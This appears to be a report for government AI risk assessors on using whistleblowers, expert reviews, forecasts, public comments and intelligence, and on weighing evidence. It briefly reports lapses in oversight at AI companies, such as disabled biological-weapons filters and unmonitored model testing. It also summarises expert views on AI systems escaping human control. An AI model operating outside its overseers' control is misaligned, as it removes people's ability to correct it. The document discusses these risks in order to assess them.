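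| What is the remedy? | Damages, court orders and legal fees; a fine of up to $10,000 for the employer | The job back, double back pay, and compensation that includes legal costs | Compensation and other remedies under national law |
| What is its status? | In force since January 2026 | A proposal; in committee in June 2026 | In force; AI Act breaches covered since 2 August 2026 |

Before talking, an insider should check which recipients the law covers. California's SB 53 protects disclosures to "a federal authority" without defining the term. CAISI probably counts, since it is part of the Commerce Department, but LawAI doubts that members of Congress do. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers disclosures to Congress, regulators and law enforcement. CAISI tests models but doesn't regulate anyone, so the federal bill might give an engineer who talked to it less clear protection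 than SB 53 does.

Neither American text clearly protects insiders who talk to a foreign body such as AISI or to a private consultancy, even one working for the government, as Gladstone was. A department that hires consultants to interview insiders could send one of its own officials to each interview. The sources would then also be speaking to a federal authority, which might be enough to protect them.

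SB 53 also leaves out contractors. Legislators removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in models, so contractors may well see a problem first. The contractors who used Anthropic's models while the biological-weapons filters were off would have had no clear protection under SB 53 if they had reported it.

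The law's main section on AI whistleblowers applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI. A source at a smaller developer may have to rely on older laws.

Even an employee with a good legal claim has to show why the company fired them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

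SB 53 makes such cases easier for employees to win. According to FindLaw's text of the law, the employee must show that a protected disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the person anyway. A judge deciding whether to issue a temporary order to protect an employee must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff.

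The $10,000 fine is unlikely to worry a large company. SB 53 defines large companies as those with revenue above $500 million a year, and a company at that threshold takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, but the employee might have to go without a salary until it ends. Under the federal bill, an employee could take a case to a jury if the Labor Department had not decided it within 180 days. Employers could not use contracts to take away these rights or force employees into private arbitration.

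Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, but Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed it still in committee in June 2026, so its protections were not yet in force. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to act on AI before the November elections. An official should check the current status of both measures before telling a source what protection federal law offers.

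The EU's channel seems the best of the three at keeping a source's name secret. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people anonymously send documents to the AI Office and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office encrypts reports and restricts which of its staff can read them. It promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and normally to give feedback within three months.

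Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the EU rules that protections against retaliation have explicitly covered reports of AI Act breaches only since 2 August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, adds that these protections apply to people whose contracts are under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's inbox, but if they were fired for it, they probably couldn't use EU law to get their job back.

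California, by contrast, has fairly strong rules against retaliation, but LawAI found no requirement for the attorney general to keep a whistleblower's name secret. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, tell the whistleblower each month what they are doing about the report, and inform their directors every quarter. LawAI warns that companies could probably work out who sent many of these reports, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

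### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not publicly identify the information.

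The researchers dispute this. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Korbak wrote that he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms at the time. They added that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

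More details came out later in the month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

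Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three and that at least some of their work involved outside safety experts. The public does not know what they shared, or which rule OpenAI thinks they broke. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A researcher could remove everything they considered sensitive from a document and believe the rest was safe to share, while the company still considered the rest sensitive. To settle that, someone would need to see the material and the policy in force at the time.

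The disappearing messages don't prove that someone leaked either. A leaker would want to use them, but so would many people who value their privacy. Suppose four in five leakers turn them on, and two in five innocent people who chat with outside experts do too. Finding them would then only double the odds that someone had leaked. They also make it harder for an innocent person to prove what they wrote.

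SB 53 might not help the researchers much, whoever is right. METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so the law does not protect disclosures to them. The researchers would have a better case if they could show that their safety warnings to managers contributed to the dismissals.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say what the three researchers had shared and with whom. The lawmakers clearly meant to help, but a full answer to the second request could expose other people who had spoken to the researchers in confidence.

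The same letter gives an example of what governments miss without insiders. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it wrote to Casar on 31 August in reply to an earlier letter.

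### How fear changes the evidence

Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers were now afraid to speak. The three had an obvious interest in the dispute and no longer worked at OpenAI, so this is not strong evidence of how its staff feel. But the dismissals probably had some effect. Employees don't know exactly what the three did, so cautious people may avoid anything similar, including conversations their managers would have allowed.

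This fear could easily lead an assessor to think that staff had become less worried about safety. In the invented company from the last section, the assessor interviewed 50 worried people and 45 others. If fear made half of the worried people unwilling to talk, the assessor would interview 25 of them and the same 45 others. The worried share of the interviewees would fall from about 53% to about 36%, even though nobody had changed their mind about the company's safety.

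A record of refusals to be interviewed can help an assessor interpret changes in complaints, especially if it includes people's reasons. If refusals rise sharply after a dismissal, a fall in complaints is weak evidence that safety has improved.

### Why companies guard against leaks

Companies have good reasons to investigate leaks. Someone can describe a valuable training method in a short conversation, and a rival who hears it may save months of work. The person passing on the secret may also be a spy. On 13 October, OpenAI said that it had found a device hidden in its offices (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*).

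The Free Press Journal reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. The arrest doesn't prove guilt or show who would have received the recordings. It also gives no reason to suspect the three researchers, since OpenAI's complaint against them was about how they handled information. But the case does show that the risk of insiders stealing secrets is serious enough for companies to take real precautions. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who want tighter controls on what AI company employees can see.

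Those controls would address some of the complaints about weak security that Gladstone heard, but they would also make reporting harder and riskier for future sources. If fewer employees can open a document, fewer can report what is in it, and the company has a shorter list of suspects when someone does. A security team that sees an engineer copying files and sending encrypted messages can't tell at first whether the engineer is talking to a regulator or a foreign government.

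Assessors can reduce the conflict by not collecting secrets they don't need. To learn whether a company skipped a safety test, an interviewer needs to know what the test was for and who cancelled it, but rarely needs to know how the company trained the model. The interviewer should tell the source this at the start. Collecting fewer secrets lowers the risk of a trade-secret lawsuit and limits what a thief could learn from the assessor's notes.

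### Hiding who said what

Removing a name is often not enough to hide a source. Each extra detail shrinks the group of people who could have spoken:

people who fit = number of staff × share who fit the first detail × share of those who fit the next, and so on

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 60 are security engineers. Twenty of those engineers joined before 2024, and four of the 20 attended a meeting in March. If a report quotes "a long-serving security engineer who was at the March meeting", the company can narrow its search to those four people. If it then checks which of them opened a particular document, it may find the source in an afternoon.

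Quotations can also identify someone in combination. If a report calls the same person "Engineer A" throughout, a reader can combine every detail about Engineer A. One quotation might fit 20 people and another 15, but perhaps only one person fits both. It is usually safer to give each quotation its own description, and to state separately how many people the assessors interviewed so that readers don't mistake five quotations from one person for five witnesses.

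An interviewer's note might read, "A security engineer who came from Google told us that an agent ran unmonitored on the night of 14 March." The published version could be, "A member of technical staff with first-hand knowledge said that an agent had run unmonitored overnight in the first half of the year." This omits Google, the source's exact job and the date, but readers still learn what happened and how the source knew. A few officials could see the fuller version if the source agreed. Assessors should leave details out rather than invent false ones, because someone may rely on a false detail.

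Assessors can also make interviews less conspicuous. If an assessor meets only two people from a team of 20, the company knows whom to suspect. Interviewing all 20 and asking everyone the same questions means that a meeting no longer singles anyone out. This takes longer, but it also reduces the bias that comes from hearing only volunteers. Waiting before publishing helps too, since a finding that appears a week after an interview is easy to trace.

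The government should log who opens the file of names. Two people might need the names to arrange follow-up interviews, but the analysts who write the report do not. The reported checks at OpenAI are also a reason to avoid leaving traces on a source's phone. Interviewers should agree with the source on how to make contact, and should avoid the source's work email and devices.

### What an assessor cannot promise

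A company that sues a former employee over trade secrets could ask a judge to order the assessor to hand over notes from confidential interviews, and a congressional committee could subpoena them. Many American states protect journalists who refuse to name their sources, but a government official or consultant can't count on the same protection.

Anyone can also request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies may withhold trade secrets and private personal information, so a source's name would probably stay hidden. But the act's exemption for confidential sources covers only law-enforcement records, and most AI risk assessments don't qualify. An agency might black out the name in interview notes but leave in a detail that colleagues would recognise. Officials who keep identifying details out of their notes will have less to black out later.

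American officials must generally preserve records of their work, so they can't protect insiders by setting their own messages to disappear. They can leave out names and details that nobody needs, and ask their lawyers in advance how long they must keep the file of names. Destroying that file after a court has demanded it could be a crime.

Officials should explain the limits of confidentiality to a source in plain words before the interview. An official might say: "We won't put your name in the report or give it to your employer. Two of us will know your name. A court or Congress could order us to hand over our notes, and we might have to obey. We would warn you first if the law let us." Some people will decide not to talk after hearing that, but those who go ahead will know what they have agreed to and are more likely to trust what the official tells them later.

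The source and the assessor should also agree on what to do if the company fires the source. To win a retaliation case, the source would probably have to prove that they made a disclosure and that the company knew or suspected it. If the only proof is in the assessor's secret notes, the promise of secrecy could leave the source without a case. The assessor can keep a dated record of the interview and agree to confirm it only at the source's request. Under the federal bill, the Labor Department would notify the employer of any complaint, so a source would have to give up their anonymity to seek compensation.

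## Scientific reviews, expert forecasts, public comments and intelligence

Officials can use scientific reviews, expert forecasts, public comments and intelligence without a company's permission, even if the company stops cooperating and its staff are too frightened to talk. Except for intelligence, these sources reveal little about what happens inside a company.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

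The best-known scientific review of AI risk is the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments requested at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The second edition came out in February 2026. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the UK government commissioned that edition and AISI staff helped organise the work.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and a team of more than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then sent a full draft to senior researchers, to companies and civil society groups, and to a panel of experts nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

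Governments chose some of the reviewers but did not control the text. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the writers had full discretion over the content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown a summary later but also lets them weaken sentences they dislike. The AI report's writers can publish unwelcome findings, but governments can more easily ignore those findings because they did not approve them.

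China nominated a panel member, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is not listed as nominating one. This may make the report less persuasive in Washington, but it doesn't weaken the evidence. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could correct technical mistakes, but they also had a reason to ask for gentler wording, so it helps that the writers made the final decisions.

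### How the report treats disagreement

The report often states that experts disagree, and some of these passages are much more useful than others. One passage covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. The passage doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view, so an official can't tell whether experts are evenly split or one side is a small minority.

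The passage on jobs is more helpful because it gives a reason why economists disagree. They make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people can, and an official can look for evidence on that narrower question.

The report cites a pilot study on whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. Forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Either probability may be high enough to justify government preparation.

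The report uses four OECD scenarios for the period to 2030, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. It calls all four plausible but doesn't give their probabilities, so it doesn't help a minister who can prepare for only one to choose between them. Officials can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would still make sense if progress stalled or sped up.

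### What a review misses

The 2026 report uses evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 even its newest evidence is a year old. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, and that this task length had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would now be a little over an hour and a half. In fact, the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may succeed less than 80% of the time on those tasks, but that probably can't explain such a large gap.

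Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledge this problem in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which announced the first of the shorter updates they now publish between editions. An official who quotes the main report should check for a newer update and give the date of the underlying evidence.

A review also has the same gaps as the published research it covers. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues could not have known that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had been off on its contractors' platforms since May 2025, because Anthropic had not yet disclosed it.

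The report is most useful for its breadth. An official who hears a surprising claim from an insider can look up what scientists already know about the subject, and officials in different countries can start from the same account of the evidence. But some of its figures about the future come from forecasting studies, so a number that appears in both the report and one of those studies counts as only one piece of evidence.

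### How structured forecasts work

Forecasts are the main evidence about dangers that have not happened yet. The simplest method is to ask experts for a numerical estimate, as Gladstone did when it polled a handful of researchers. Structured methods add steps that make the experts less likely to misunderstand the question or defer to one another.

The most common method is Delphi. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the answers and reasons without names, and each expert can revise their answer. The organisers may repeat this several times before combining the final answers.

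Suppose the organisers ask experts how likely AI is to cause a major power cut by 2030. One expert says 2% and another says 30%. Their reasons show that the first meant a national blackout and the second meant any cut that lasts an hour. Once the organisers define "major", the two may agree. If they still disagree, their reasons should at least explain why. Hiding the experts' names also makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one.

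*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts typically give the lowest and highest plausible values, then their best guess, and then how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. People tend to be overconfident when asked only for a best guess, and thinking about the extremes first helps reduce this.

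*Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes that structured methods are standard in high-stakes fields, such as nuclear regulation. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail, but AI experts have much less evidence to use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also reports that few people understand both AI development and the fields where it might do harm, such as biology. Participants in the workshop behind that paper discussed using AI models as simulated experts, which would be far cheaper, but some worried that nobody had properly tested the idea. Simulated experts could also make the same mistakes as each other, so consulting 50 copies of one model might add little to consulting one.

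This problem also affects real experts, though less severely. By the last round they have all read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

### A forecast of AI catastrophes

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted in late 2025 with 272 experts from many countries. The experts were asked how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by late 2030 under two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carried on as usual with no new AI safeguards, and in the other they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

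The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if everyone carried on as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
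| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

These numbers are alarming, but the definition of "catastrophe" was broad. An event counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did equivalent damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005, would have counted because it did more than $100 billion of damage. A minister who hears "a one-in-five chance of catastrophe" will probably imagine something much worse.

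Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues point out that one of these tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. The definitions differ so much that both sets of figures could be right.

The figures are also averages, which a few very worried experts can raise a lot. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the average is 14%. Each expert judged only the risks they knew about, so most of the figures come from fewer than 272 people. As with safety researchers inside companies, some experts may have chosen their subject because it already worried them.

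An official might be tempted to combine the 18 risks. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But the risks are not independent. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one event could count as two catastrophes. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The experts didn't estimate the combined chance, so the study can't be cited for one.

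The forecasts run until late 2030, and there are no results to compare them with yet. Some results may never be clear. For example, people could easily disagree about whether democracy had suffered catastrophic damage and whether AI had caused it.

### Scoring forecasts

The usual score, the squared gap between forecast and result, rewards honesty. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 10% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.09. Saying 0% or 20% instead would raise the expected score to 0.10, which is worse.

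Checking forecasts against outcomes works well when forecasters answer many questions that soon have clear answers, but catastrophes are too rare for this, and lower probabilities are even harder to check. If one forecaster gives AI a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another gives it 0.1%, even 100 years without a disaster would favour the second by only about 2.5 to 1. Yet a government should spend far more on prevention if the first forecaster is right.

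The best available check is to score the same people on related questions with earlier answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a tournament it had held in 2022 for 169 superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But they underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

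The institute also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize.

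In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median forecast therefore scores 0.16, better than the 0.25 that an answer of 50% would get. But the experts were probably very wrong about the timing. If the chance had been the same every year, a 60% chance by 2040 would imply only about a 7% chance by the end of November 2026. Most of them presumably expected AI to improve, so they would have given the early years an even lower chance.

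Surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys on when AI will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the one from 2023. LEAP tracks such changes by surveying the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first time LEAP repeated a question from its opening round.

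Officials should therefore suspect that expert forecasts, especially old ones, underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will improve. That doesn't mean they should raise every forecast of disaster by the same amount. Better AI can also help defenders, and forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right about the risk to power grids.

Murphy and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, with the rest coming from each expert's own uncertainty. Recruiting more experts would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty of each expert.

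### What the public tells regulators

Before making a rule, a US federal agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Agencies also invite comments just to gather information. Anyone can reply, so officials may hear from people no assessor would have thought to interview, such as a nurse whose hospital has bought a faulty AI product. Comments on unreleased models are much less useful, because the developers are usually the only commenters who know anything about them.

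*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined the evidence that commenters gave to ten agencies about AI. It began with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. It excluded 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals. It also excluded near-copies and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

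They then used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find each sentence that cited a source and match it to its link, footnote or reference. To check the model, they marked up 101 documents by hand. The model found about 90% of the citing sentences, and about 82% of the sentences it picked out were correct. The researchers used databases, web searches and their own reading to sort the sources into research articles, legal sources, government material and websites. They also checked whether commenters were citing their own organisation's work.

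Businesses cited sources less often than any other kind of organisation, though individuals cited them least of all. In comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often, and civil society groups cited every kind of source at least twice as often. Businesses relied mainly on websites.

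Businesses were also not unusual in citing themselves. About 5% of commenters (38) made 55% of the self-citations. Thirteen were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. An official who reads a comment with 40 references should therefore check how many the commenter wrote, whoever the commenter is.

About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed when the comment arrived. The share was similar across the groups after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Citing preprints may be reasonable, since an agency that waited for peer review might be reading about models no longer in use.

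### Influence through volume

Tran and colleagues tested a concern that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. A well-funded party can gain an advantage by sending regulators more technical material than they, or anyone else, can check. Suppose 20 charities and academics each send an agency ten pages, while one developer sends 600 pages of test results and engineering analysis. The developer has written three-quarters of the pages. The agency has to consider all 800 pages, and the charities probably can't afford an engineer to look for mistakes in the developer's work.

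The study found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture, which is useful evidence against a simple account in which companies overwhelm regulators with references. But citations are a poor measure of the problem, because a developer can write "our internal tests show no such risk", a technical claim that nobody outside can check, without citing anything. The researchers also compared comments of equal length, so their main result doesn't show who sent the most pages. They left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put much of its technical detail, but this probably didn't change the averages much because only 165 submissions had several attachments.

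The study did not measure whether any of the evidence changed a rule. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research finding that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules, which found that when agencies referred to a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it, so a company's name in the final document is weak evidence that the company influenced the rule.

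Mass campaigns make it easier to produce comments in large numbers. Tran and colleagues show two comments from one campaign, by an animation artist and a small business owner, that use almost the same words to describe how AI threatened their livelihoods. Such comments show that people cared enough to sign, but the shared wording makes them weak evidence of how much work each person has lost.

Officials can limit the effect of the volume of comments by listing the factual claims instead of counting comments or pages. For each claim, they can record who made it, what evidence came with it and whether anyone independent could check it. They should also ask who funds each group. If a developer and three of its trade associations make the same claim, the four comments may all come from one source. If an important claim depends on a company's private data, the agency can ask for the data or give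 the claim less weight.

### What intelligence agencies can learn

Intelligence agencies can learn about foreign developers by intercepting messages, recruiting people inside the companies and photographing data centres from space. They may find out how many advanced chips a developer really has, whether it is training an unannounced model, or what it has promised its country's army. CAISI's tests of Chinese models can't reveal this because they cover only released models.

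Agencies can also help detect the theft of models. A company may notice that someone has copied a large file without knowing who did it, while an agency watching a foreign spy service may see the file arrive. Theft is hard to prove without such evidence, because a foreign model that behaves like an American one could be a stolen copy or could have been trained on the American model's answers, a method called distillation. Agencies may in turn need the company's help, since American law restricts how they can spy on American firms.

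If an agency confirmed a theft, it might not be able to tell the public how it knew, because the thieves could use the explanation to find the informant or close the gap in their security. Published assessments therefore tend to give conclusions with little of the supporting evidence.

The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) is an official public example of intelligence that covers AI. The agencies are required by law to produce it and released it on 18 March. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the assessment calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", notes its use in combat and names China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States. Wang's *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026) adds that it lists AI and quantum computing as critical emerging technologies.

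Anyone who follows published test results could have reached the same view of China. The agencies may have excellent secret evidence for it, but readers can't tell. Readers therefore learn what the agencies think, which is worth knowing, but get little new reason to agree.

Omissions are just as hard to interpret. Defense One points out that the assessment omits disinformation. The agencies may have thought the threat had shrunk or that other threats mattered more, or somebody may have preferred not to mention it. The assessment also concentrates on the coming year, so it could leave out a danger three years away even if the defences would take three years to build.

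The assessment is a joint product of many agencies. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented it to Congress. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, said that the briefing gave the agencies' assessments, not personal opinions. That is reassuring, but a joint text can hide disagreements between agencies that a minister would want to know about.

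Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons. Their claims about mobile weapons laboratories relied heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Outside scientists and journalists couldn't question him or compare his story with the other evidence. Claims about a secret Chinese model could also be false and hard for outsiders to check, especially if a foreign government planted them to make the model's developers look stronger or weaker than they were.

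A few people outside the intelligence agencies can check secret evidence, including members of the congressional intelligence committees and officials with the right clearances. A department that plans to rely on an intelligence claim about AI should have one of its own cleared AI specialists read the underlying reports, because an intelligence analyst may be good at judging whether an informant is honest but less able to tell whether the model the informant describes is technically possible.

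The department can also ask the agency whether it would have reached the same conclusion from public evidence alone. If so, the published assessment can cite that evidence so that readers can check it. Otherwise, the minister should know that the conclusion depends on material very few people have examined.

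## Weighing and combining the evidence

An assessor may have a company's risk report, a government test, notes from 30 interviews and an intelligence summary that only two colleagues are allowed to read, but the minister wants one answer. Auditors and intelligence analysts have had this problem for decades, and both professions have written rules for it. AI risk assessors generally don't have to follow these rules, but they can borrow from both sets.

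### What auditors count as good evidence

Auditors of American government programmes follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. The current version applies to performance audits (which examine how well a programme works) that began on or after 15 December 2025. Its section on evidence, *Requirements*, tells auditors to obtain sufficient and appropriate evidence.

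Evidence is sufficient when there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the auditors' findings are reasonable. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of a wrong conclusion is greater, and may need less when the evidence is strong. For example, a single original access log can establish who was able to copy a model's files when ten opinions about the company's security may not.

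Appropriateness is about quality, and has three parts:

- **Relevance** means that the evidence has a logical connection to the question. A model's refusal to discuss nerve agents is not relevant to whether a thief could steal it.
- **Validity** means that the evidence measures what it is supposed to measure. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff was not a valid test of whether a risk was "very low", because the lowest answer covered everything below 50%.
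- **Reliability** means that the evidence is consistent and that someone can check it.

GAO warns that a large volume of evidence does not make up for a lack of relevance, validity or reliability. A developer's 600 pages of test results can therefore be weaker evidence than one page from its security team if the results lack any of these qualities.

Under the same rules, testimony is stronger when the witness is unbiased, has direct knowledge, and can speak without intimidation. Few AI insiders meet all three conditions, since former staff may hold a grudge and current staff may be afraid. The assessor should record which conditions each witness meets, because a single mark would hide the difference between a frightened witness and an ill-informed one.

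Auditors who rely on information from the organisation they audit must find out what its officials did to ensure it was reliable. If a company reports that its monitoring catches 95% of dangerous actions, an assessor should ask who measured that, on which cases, and whether anyone checked. The assessor can then repeat the calculation or look for evidence elsewhere. Auditors may also ask managers to confirm in writing that their information is accurate and complete. Written confirmation makes it harder for the company to change its account later, but it doesn't independently verify that account.

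### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence agencies in NATO countries often give each piece of raw information two grades. The source's record gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the information gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 are for sources and information that nobody can judge yet.

Grading the source and the information separately is useful because a source's usual reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. Suppose a security engineer whose earlier accounts were accurate reports a friend's story about a missing model file. The grade might be B3, for a usually reliable source and a possibly true story. If a notorious exaggerator reported the same missing file and the company's logs confirmed it, the grade might be D1.

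Most insiders are speaking to an assessor for the first time, so their reliability rating should be F, which means that their reliability cannot yet be judged, not that it is poor. An official who discards all F-rated evidence will lose most insider evidence.

In practice, the two grades are often not fully independent, because people tend to give matching ones, such as A1 or B2. A rumour from a trusted source can therefore get a better number than it deserves. One remedy is to have a second person grade the information without knowing who supplied it. People also interpret the same code differently on different occasions, so it helps to add a description in words.

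*Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, calls for such descriptions. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The factors the directive lists include a source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, and the age of the information. A description of an AI insider might read, "The source is a current engineer who manages access to model files, saw the log in June, and opposes the company's release schedule. We had not spoken to this person before."

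### From five reports to a probability

Grades describe individual pieces of evidence. An assessor can use odds to combine the evidence. All the numbers in this example are invented.

An assessor is considering the claim that a company's security is inadequate. Before any interviews, the assessor gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, perhaps because about one in five similar companies had failed an outside security audit. Then an insider reports that security is poor. The assessor estimates that an insider would make such a report 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, since people complain about security at well-protected companies too. The report is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true.

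odds after the report = odds before the report × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Tripling those odds gives 3 to 4, a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 4), or about 43%. Each further independent report triples the odds again.

| Independent reports | Odds that security is inadequate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
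| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| 4 | 81 to 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 243 to 4 | 98% |

Now suppose that all five people are repeating what one colleague told them. The first report still multiplies the odds by three. The other four add nothing, because those people would have repeated the story whether or not it was true. The probability stays at about 43%.

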